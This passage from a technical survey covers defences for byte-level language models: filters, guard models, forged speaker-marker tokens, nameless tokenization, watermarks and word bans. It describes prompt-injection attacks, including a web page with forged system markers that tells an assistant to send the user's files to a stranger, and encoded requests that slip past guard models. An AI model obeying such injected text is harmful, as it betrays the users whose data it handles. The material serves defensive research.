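Another defence splits the input randomly into non-canonical tokens, to try to break up a harmful string that depends on one particular split. *Broken Tokens?* mentions earlier work on using non-canonical splits for defence, but doesn't test it. Its benchmark results suggest that heavy random splitting would make some models much less accurate. It would also put every request into a form that safety training may cover less well.

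A flat byte model has no splits to vary. Software could randomly move the patch boundaries in a patch model, but moving just one lowered BLT-1B's accuracy on the maths answers described earlier.

### Filters for models without tokens

The simplest way to keep the characters-per-token filter is to keep a tokenizer for it. The filter takes only text as input, so it can check prompts before they reach a byte-level model, which never receives the tokens. Its accuracy should not change.

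Developers might prefer to use numbers that a patch model already computes, such as the average number of bytes per patch. No one appears to have tested this as a filter, and the designs suggest that it would work better for some models than for others:

- BLT's patches should be shorter, because encoded text should often be hard to predict.
- Bolmo's patches should shrink much as tokens do, provided that its copy of the tokenizer's boundaries is still accurate on encoded text.
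- HAT's word patches would keep the same average length under a shift cipher, which leaves the spaces and the length of every word unchanged.
- Fixed-length patches carry no signal.

H-Net is harder to predict. If its boundaries mostly follow spaces, as in the converted models, it would have the same problem as HAT.

A filter for a flat byte model could use the model's average loss or entropy per byte. Base64 text has 64 common symbols, so the loss can reach 6 bits per byte if the model can't predict the text, compared with about 1 bit for ordinary English. Binary code would be harder to catch. It has only two symbols, so once the model has recognized the pattern, the loss is at most about 1 bit per byte, similar to English. Zychlinski and Kainan found that perplexity, a measure based on the average loss per token, separated encoded from ordinary prompts less clearly than token length did.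 An entropy filter may therefore be weaker than the token-length filter it replaces.

The writer of a prompt can also influence where a patch-based filter's boundaries fall. A standard BPE tokenizer splits text at spaces first, so preceding words usually don't affect how it splits a string. BLT sets patch boundaries using the entropy at each byte, which depends on the preceding text, so it can split the same string differently in different prompts. A filter could reduce this effect by processing each piece of text separately.

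### Guard models that read the same units

Many providers also use a guard model, a separate, often smaller model that checks requests or answers for harmful content. Altıntaş and colleagues note that the 2025 attack also got past guard models such as LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. If the guard and the main model use different tokenizers, an altered word may split into familiar pieces for one and unfamiliar pieces for the other.

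Two byte-level models would receive the same units, which removes this source of disagreement. If they are patch models, they could still group the bytes differently. A developer could use the same boundary rule for both, but they would then share any weakness in it.

Reading bytes would leave a more basic mismatch between the guard and the main model, because it doesn't teach a small guard to decode a cipher. Zychlinski and Kainan point out that guards often fail to recognize encoded requests that the main model can follow, which can happen because the two were trained on different data. Developers could give both models harmless encoded texts, find the encodings that only the main model can read, and then either train the guard on those encodings or block them.

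## Reserved tokens that mark who is speaking

A disguised request still reaches the model as the user's words. An attacker can also try to change the apparent speaker by writing text that the model treats as a system message or tool result. Chat models protect against this by marking speakers with reserved tokens, but the protection fails when software converts typed characters into those tokens. Byte-level models can have the same protection with only a few extra symbols.

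### How a conversation becomes one sequence

A chat template, a short script supplied with the model, joins the messages of a conversation and inserts reserved tokens to show whether each message comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Templates use few of these tokens; *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) counts four in the template of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 13 in that of Gemma-4-31B. Some templates don't mark every change of speaker. In one older format from Mistral AI, the system message goes at the start of the first user message by default, with no speaker marker between them.

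A reserved token has a number and a name made of ordinary letters and punctuation. During chat training, the model learns to treat the number as a change of speaker. The tokenizer's settings determine whether a typed name stays plain text, as Willison (2024) shows with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, its tokenizer turns the name of the assistant marker into the single number 32001, but with the split_special_tokens option it produces the numbers of six ordinary tokens.

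The default makes forgery possible. Suppose an assistant summarizes a web page for a user. The page contains the name of the marker that ends a user message, then the name of the marker that opens a system message, then an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. If the tokenizer converts both names into reserved tokens, the model receives the same numbers as it would for a real system message, and the user may never notice.

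### Most tokenizers allow it

In a 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and tested the 256 that had a usable tokenizer and chat template. All 256 tokenizers turned marker names in a user's message into reserved numbers. Willison had suggested using the library function that fills in the chat template, but wanted confirmation that it was safe. The audit found that users could also forge markers through that function in 99.6% of the models tested.

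The split_special_tokens option still left 56.6% of the models forgeable. It only affects tokens that the developer has labelled as special, and many developers don't label all of their markers. The unlabelled ones most often mark tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning, which matter most for agents. With the option on, 84.7% of Qwen models and 72.2% of DeepSeek models were still forgeable, but none of the models from Meta, Google or OpenAI were.

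### A tokenizer with no names for its markers

Nameless tokenization removes the route from a name to its number. It has three steps:

1. The software copies the tokenizer and empties the table that links marker names to reserved numbers. The copy splits ordinary text as before.
2. It fills the chat template with placeholders instead of messages. Any marker name in the result must come from the template, so the software replaces it with the reserved number directly.
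3. It puts the messages back and runs all the text between markers through the copied tokenizer.

If $E$ is the copied tokenizer and $C$ is the set of reserved numbers, then for every text $t$

$$E(t) \cap C = \varnothing$$

This holds no matter how an attacker spells a marker, because the copy has no entry that maps to a reserved number. It doesn't cover services that let callers send token numbers directly.

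Yang and colleagues also tested 16,415 marker names altered by, for example, different capitalization, added spaces, invisible characters or full-width letters. Without a defence, 27.3% still produced a reserved number. This fell to 5.1% with split_special_tokens and 0.0% with nameless tokenization. Filters that search for the names also blocked every string, but they do this by changing the message.

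Users may ask a model about a log file or chat template that contains the model's own marker names. On 200 tasks that required copying, inspecting or editing such text, models got 8.5% right with standard tokenization, partly because copying a marker name can make a model output the real marker and end its answer. Deleting the names reduced the score to 2.2%, while nameless tokenization raised it to 59.9%. On ordinary tasks without an attack, the two tokenizations produced identical token sequences, and accuracy was 88.9% compared with 89.1%. The difference came from one model whose results vary slightly between runs.

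### How much the real marker helps an attacker

Blocking forged markers does not block most of the attacks that use them. Yang and colleagues gave five models 296 classification and reading tasks, then added an instruction to ignore the task and output a certain code. Only the text introducing the instruction varied. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded:

| Introduction | Standard tokenization | Marker names deleted | Nameless tokenization |
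|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 92.8 |
| Forged system message | 46.9 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 7.4 |

Most of the forged user turn's extra success came from text that only looked like a boundary. The reserved tokens added only 7.1 points, and they added nothing when the instruction was worded differently. Forged tool results depended much more on the reserved tokens, but only two of the models had a tool role, and nearly all of the drop without those tokens came from one of them, Qwen3.8-27B.

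The forged system message worked better as plain text than with real markers. In the version for Llama, the real markers leave an empty user turn after the forged message, which may have weakened the attack.

Real markers matter more when the system message already warns the model. The researchers added a sentence telling it to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it, with these results in percent:

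| Model | Instruction alone | Forged user turn | Forged user turn, nameless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 99.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |

The warning stopped Llama and Ministral from following nearly all plain instructions, but a forged turn got around it almost every time. Removing the real markers made a large difference for these two models but none for gpt-oss-20b, which followed the plain instruction anyway.

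### Control symbols for bytes

If a byte-level model spelled out its markers in ordinary characters, a marker typed by a user would be identical to a real one. Developers have three better options.

The simplest way to reserve tokens in a byte-level model is to give them numbers that no byte can have. ByT5's vocabulary has 256 byte values and three control symbols, 259 in total. Those three don't mark speakers, but a developer could add speaker markers in the same way. *EvaByte* describes a model with 320 symbols, 64 of them special. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, 64 extra rows add only about 262,000 numbers to each of the input and output embedding matrices. The protection comes from keeping control symbols separate from the bytes that encode text, so it doesn't need a large vocabulary.

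Developers can also use the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8. This keeps the list at 256 symbols, but Gemma's 13 markers would use all 13 values. It is also less robust than adding a symbol numbered 256, because unchecked raw bytes from a file or website could include a control value but could not produce the number 256. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* points out that invalid UTF-8 can break programs that expect valid text, so developers also need to handle control values in the output carefully.

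A third option is to send the speaker's identity through a separate channel. The software labels every byte $x_i$ with a speaker $r_i$, and the model adds a vector for each:

$$e_i = T(x_i) + S(r_i)$$

The text determines only $x_i$, so a user can't take on the system's role by typing. Developers could also give each speaker a separate set of byte vectors. Four speakers would need 1,024 rows, compared with about 804,000 with the gpt-oss vocabulary. The model would still need a few control symbols in its output, for example to end its turn or call a tool.

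Yang and colleagues' tests of subword models suggest that a separate channel can help, but that the design matters. They compared three versions of one model, all with standard tokenization. One had no separate channel, one added speaker vectors as in the formula, and one used ASIDE, a method that represents instructions and data differently. The figures are percentages:

| | No channel | Speaker vectors | ASIDE |
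|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 86.1 | 85.1 | 74.7 |
| Success of plain instruction | 7.4 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Success of misspelled markers | 74.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Success of forged user turn | 61.1 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Success of forged system message | 98.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |

ASIDE stopped almost all attacks but lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. Adding nameless tokenization to the speaker-vector model cut the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0%, but raised that of forged system messages from 20.6% to 63.2%. Developers would therefore have to test a combination of defences as a whole.

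### HAT, Bolmo and the Byte Latent Transformer

Neitemeier and colleagues note that the original HAT used spare byte values for its special tokens. One of these tokens came at the start of each word, and the decoder produced it to show that a word was complete. Aleph Alpha recommends Llama's prompt format for its later chat models, such as *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*.

Unused byte values don't protect these models from forged markers if the software creates those values from marker names in the text. The public HAT software inserts the user's message into the template as text and then encodes the whole string at once, so the encoder can't distinguish a marker name typed by the user from one in the template. If it converts the template's names into control values, it will convert the user's too. Developers could prevent this by encoding messages separately and inserting the control values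 directly, as nameless tokenization does.

It is less clear how Bolmo and the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) encode speaker markers. Bolmo has one control symbol, which marks the end of a patch. Minixhofer and colleagues note that the encoder never receives this symbol, so typed text can't contain it. Speaker markers could be added as further control symbols. If they always ended a patch, each would need only one output version instead of two.

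However, if Bolmo's lookup of old token vectors includes Olmo's reserved tokens, typing a marker's name would again bring in the real marker's vector. Developers can avoid this by leaving reserved tokens out of the lookup.

The hash tables in BLT pose a smaller risk. A typed string might share a row with a string that contains a marker, but it wouldn't have the marker's own vector. BLT's small boundary model would also need the new symbols, because it has to process the same conversation.

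### Markers and patch boundaries

Even a marker that users cannot forge can end up in the same patch as message text. Suppose a model uses four-byte patches, and a single control symbol M separates a user's message, "Thanks", from the answer, "Sure". The patches would be "Than", "ksMS" and "ure", so the second patch mixes the end of the user's message, the change of speaker and the start of the answer. If the user adds two exclamation marks, M moves to the start of a patch. The user can therefore influence which text shares a patch with the marker.

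Subword models have a similar problem when developers write markers as ordinary text. Mistral AI warns that the closing bracket of such a marker can merge with the first word of the answer.

Each patch design could mishandle markers in its own way:

- In BLT, the marker that opens the assistant's turn may not start a new patch, because it is almost certain after the end of a user's message.
- In Bolmo, a marker that isn't the last symbol in its patch reaches the global model only indirectly, through what the encoder has carried forward.
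- HAT's word rules need an exception that keeps control values separate from neighbouring words.

For all of them, the software should start a new patch before every marker and another after it, whatever the usual rule or predictor would do. The global model then gets a separate vector for each change of speaker, and no patch mixes two speakers' text. This adds only a few patches per message. With a separate speaker channel, the software should also start a new patch wherever the speaker changes.

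Developers would need to use these forced boundaries in training too, since moving boundaries in a finished model can reduce its accuracy. They could test the result by varying the length of a user's message and checking whether the model follows the system message equally well.

### Persuasion in plain text

Control symbols prevent text from producing a real marker, but they don't make a model ignore instructions in a web page or a user's message. In Yang and colleagues' tests, nameless tokenization blocked every forged marker, yet plain instructions and misspelled markers succeeded about as often as before. A byte-level model with perfectly separate control symbols could still follow such text.

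Resisting it depends on training, which doesn't always work. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to rank messages by role, but the model nearly always followed the plain instruction, even when the system message warned against it. The instruction only asked for a harmless code, so this doesn't show that the model would obey a dangerous one. But the model received the correct speaker markers and still didn't follow the ranking.

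## Watermarks and rules on output

Developers can also control a model's output without relying on its training, by using software to change the scores the model gives to possible next symbols before one is chosen. Watermarking software does this to leave a hidden statistical pattern that people can later use to check whether a model wrote the text. Developers also change scores to block certain words or enforce a format. These changes apply to a list of token scores in a subword model, but a byte-level model has only 256 scores to change, plus those of any control symbols.

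### How a green list marks a text

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list watermark. It repeats three steps for each new token:

1. The software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list, with a fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens, and a red list.
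3. The software adds a bonus $\delta$ to the score of every green token, then samples as usual.

A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If "ant" and "spider" each have a probability of 50% and only "spider" is green, the bonus raises the probability of "spider" to 88%. But a red token with a probability of 99% keeps at least 93%, even if all the alternatives are green. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices between several plausible words, and rarely changes a nearly certain word, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

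The detector needs the key but not the model. It splits the text into $T$ tokens, rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, $G$:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens with $\gamma = 0.5$ should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A threshold of $z = 4$ requires 129 green tokens, which an unwatermarked text reaches by chance about three times in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 watermarked texts of this length with a bonus of 2. These averaged 159.5 green tokens, a $z$ of 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorized.

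Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude use versions of a related method, SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method makes choices using the key and a few preceding words instead of an ordinary random number. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act.

### Why the detector needs the right tokenizer

A green list consists of token numbers, which differ between tokenizers. With a space in front, "watermark" is a single token in Qwen2.5, "waterm" plus "ark" in Pythia, and "water" plus "mark" in OpenLLaMA. A detector with the wrong tokenizer rebuilds unrelated lists, so its count of green tokens stays near chance.

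Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, measured this on three small models, with thresholds that flagged 1% of human texts. With the right tokenizer, the green-list detector found 99.6% of marked texts and the SynthID detector found all of them. With other tokenizers, the detectors found less than 2% and 0.6%, respectively. Trying several tokenizers adds false alarms. When Wang and Li tried six, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, 5.8% of human texts were flagged by at least one detector.

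Outside auditors face the same difficulty. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for Claude's watermark without the key. Desyatirikov first had to infer from token counts that Claude's tokenizer groups digits in threes, in order to know which digits of a long number could influence the next word.

Even with the right tokenizer, a detector can split a text into different tokens from those the model generated. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives an example in which a model generates "(space)no" and then "body", but the tokenizer encodes "(space)nobody" as one token. Such mismatches occurred in 15.5% to 39.4% of 200-token texts, depending on the model and language, but affected at most 0.4% of tokens. The detector usually loses little evidence as a result. Yan and Murawaki's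 remedy is to generate a few more tokens to see whether the mismatch disappears and, if it doesn't, go back and choose a different token. This improved detection overall, including after attacks on the text, but it can't stop later edits from causing new mismatches, because a typing error or an invisible character can change how a whole word splits.

### Two watermarks defined on bytes

Two designs from October 2026 define the watermark on the bytes of the text, so their detectors don't need a tokenizer. In Wang and Li's ByteMark, the key and up to eight preceding bytes give each possible next byte a score $u$ between 0 and 1. A subword model can still write the watermark. It scores each candidate token $v$ by averaging over its $L$ bytes, then adds a bonus of 2 to the top quarter of the vocabulary:

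$$R(v) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} u_j$$

If the bytes of "ant" score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the token scores 0.7. The detector computes the average byte score $\bar u$, which should be about 0.5 in unmarked text:

$$z = \sqrt{12m}\left(\bar u - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of distinct combinations of a byte and its context. With 400 combinations and an average of 0.57, $z$ is about 4.85. Counting each combination only once keeps repeated phrases from inflating the evidence. On human-written Chinese text, counting repeats raised the share of texts with $z$ above 2 from 1.9% to 5.1%.

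ByteMark's detector found 99.5% of marked texts, about as many as the green-list detector when given the right tokenizer. When three models with different tokenizers wrote successive parts of a text, ByteMark's signal stayed level across all three parts. One of these models, OpenLLaMA-3B, generated text at 97% of its normal speed with the watermark added. ByteMark's main weakness, which other watermarks share, is that another model can blur the signal by rewriting the text. Its shared key is also a risk, because a leak would expose the watermark of every provider that uses it.

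*Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (Li, 2026) describes a watermark designed to survive edits. The method first removes spaces and invisible characters, then uses the key and one preceding byte to determine which of the 256 byte values are green. A subword model adds a bonus to tokens whose bytes are more than half green, and the detector counts green bytes. Extra spaces can't change the count, and replacing one byte affects at most two counted positions, whereas it could affect nine with ByteMark's eight bytes of context.

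Li tested the method against an attacker who could query the detector and change 5% of the words. The table gives AUC, the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. The token-based detectors cleaned up unusual characters first. Unigram uses the same green list throughout the text.

| Watermark | Qwen3-8B, unedited | Qwen3-8B, attacked | Gemma 4 E4B, unedited | Gemma 4 E4B, attacked |
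|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.857 | 0.274 | 0.894 | 0.373 |
| Unigram | 0.799 | 0.409 | 0.857 | 0.495 |
| Li's byte method | 0.754 | 0.530 | 0.848 | 0.664 |

The byte method's detection performance dropped less under attack but started lower, and on Qwen it ended close to guessing. The method also failed almost completely when an attacker inserted visible punctuation, digits or emoji between words. In a separate comparison, scoring whole characters worked about as well as scoring bytes, so the benefit seems to come from small units in general.

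False alarms are a more serious obstacle to using it. Li set a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of human texts, but it flagged up to 8.8% of those from a source left out when setting it. In an earlier test, two versions of the detector found none of 128 marked texts at a 1% false-alarm threshold. The short context probably contributes to the false alarms, because with one key, "h" after "t" is either always green or always red, so a language's common letter pairs can shift the whole count.

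### Watermarking a model that writes bytes

Both designs were tested only on subword models. Their formulas also work when the candidates are single bytes, but the signal should be weaker. When a subword model chooses between "ant" and "spider", the scores of all their letters can affect the choice. In a byte-level model, the choice is only between "a" and "s", so the scores of the later letters have little effect because those letters follow almost automatically from the first.

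In the loss measurements, more than half of a byte-level model's bytes were nearly certain. If the most likely byte has a probability of 99.9%, a watermark bonus of 2 on every other byte lowers that probability by only about 0.6 percentage points. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) states the general limit that an output needs some entropy to carry a watermark that is both undetectable and robust.

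The predictable bytes also add noise to the count. Suppose a text has 800 bytes, of which 160 are open choices, and the watermark makes 80% of those green. The other 640 are green half the time. The total is 448 green bytes, compared with 400 expected without a watermark, so $z$ is 3.4. Counting just the 160 open choices would give a $z$ of 7.6. A detector could approximate this by counting only the first letters of words, or by using a small byte-level model to estimate which bytes were hard to predict.

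Another option is to choose between whole words. The model could draft several candidates for the next word, and the software could favour those with high average byte scores. In a patch model, only the small decoder would have to run for each draft. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that measuring entropy token by token underestimates the variety of possible sequences, which supports using larger units.

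SynthID-Text would need a longer context for bytes than for tokens. Desyatirikov explains that SynthID-Text switches the watermark off whenever a context recurs. Four-token sequences seldom recur in a text, but four-byte sequences such as "(space)the" recur constantly. A longer context would keep the watermark on more often, but each edit would then damage more of the signal.

Having only 256 symbols also affects the statistics. In simulations, *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that fixed-size green lists fit the usual bell curve when the vocabulary is large compared with the text. With so few symbols, it would be safer to decide independently whether each byte is green, as that study does for its own lists.

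### Banning one word

A banned-token list sets the scores of certain tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. A score bias adds a fixed amount to a token's score, which makes the token more or less likely. The consequences for byte-level models described here follow from how these rules work, not from published tests.

Suppose a developer wants to ban "spider". If the developer blocks the token "(space)spider", the model can still write "(space)sp" and "ider", or single letters. The six letters can be split in 2⁵ = 32 ways, or 64 with the space in front, and the vocabulary may allow many of these. Blocking "ider" would also affect "cider" and "rider". A complete blocklist therefore has to include every allowed sequence of tokens that spells the word, including those that end in a longer token such as "iders".

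For bytes, one small automaton is enough. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Here the state is the number of letters of "spider" that the text has just matched:

| End of the text so far | Letters matched | Blocked next byte |
|---|---|---|
| sp | 2 | none |
| spins | 1 | none |
| spide | 5 | r |

This catches "spider" wherever it occurs, even inside "spiderweb". Spellings with capital letters need extra rules, and spellings with look-alike characters can still get through. Bolmo has two versions of "r", a plain one and one that ends a patch, and the software must block both.

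A subword model can use the same automaton if the software runs every candidate token's bytes through it. The advantage of a byte-level model is mainly simplicity, because the software checks 256 candidates at each step instead of the 201,088 in the gpt-oss models.

Blocking a word is also harder with bytes, because the block takes effect only at the word's last byte. Suppose "spider" is blocked, and the model would otherwise write "ant" 60% of the time, "spider" 35% and "spade" 5%. It will still write "spide" 35% of the time and then have to finish it as a non-word. When "(space)spider" is a single token, blocking it immediately shifts its probability to other words.

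A score bias has a related problem. A bias of −2 on the "s" would penalize every word that starts with "s". On the final "r", it would do almost nothing, lowering a probability of 99.9% to 99.3%. A better rule looks ahead:

$$P'(b) \propto P(b)\,\big[1 - (1-w)\,C(b)\big]$$

Here $C(b)$ is the probability that the model completes the unwanted word after writing byte $b$, and $w$ is the weight given to that word. The weight is 0 for a ban and $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ for a bias of −2. After "s", the model completes "spider" 87.5% of the time, so a ban raises the probability of "a" from 60% to 92%, and a bias of −2 raises it to 86%. Both results are the same as if each word were one token. Looking ahead takes extra computation. For a ban on sampled text, the software can instead return to the start of the word and sample again whenever the automaton blocks a byte.

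### Grammars and valid text

Grammar-constrained decoding uses the same idea to enforce a format, such as a list of fields that another program will read. If a field may contain only "true" or "false", the software permits "t" or "f" and then only the letters that complete the chosen word. For formats with nested brackets, the software must also track which brackets are still open. In a subword model, one token can contain a quotation mark, a bracket and a comma, so the software has to check several steps of the grammar at once, while in a byte-level model it checks one step per byte.

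A strict format leaves little room for a watermark, because a symbol with no permitted alternative can't carry a signal. Anthropic notes that, for a similar reason, code generally has less watermarking than other text.

Software can enforce valid UTF-8 in the same way because, as Moon and colleagues point out, an automaton can check it exactly. After byte 229, which begins 大 ("big"), the automaton permits only values from 128 to 191 for the next two bytes, and the text cannot end until the character is complete. Some first bytes have tighter limits. After 224, for example, the next byte must be between 160 and 191.

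Blocking invalid bytes doesn't prevent wrong characters. Moon and colleagues suggest that beam search might correct some of them. In 51 errors, their model gave the correct character a higher total probability but wrote another because it picked the most likely unit at each step.

### Several bytes at once

Automata normally work from left to right, but the diffusion version of BLT fills in a block of bytes in order of confidence. If "spider" is banned and the block contains "spi_er", the software must block "d" in the gap, even though the letters after it are already filled in. One forward and one backward pass over the block are enough to find which bytes in each gap still leave a permitted way to complete it. With six states and a block of 16 bytes, the two passes take about 49,000 simple steps, which is very little computation compared with running the model.

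Bytes chosen in the same round must be checked together. In "sp__er", "i" and "d" are each acceptable alone, but together they complete the banned word "spider". The software therefore has to fill the gaps one at a time and update the permitted bytes after each, which it can do without rerunning the model.

When the model drafts a block and then verifies it byte by byte, the software can apply the rule during verification and reject the draft from the first forbidden byte onward. It can also apply a watermark based on preceding bytes at this step, because those bytes are fixed by then.
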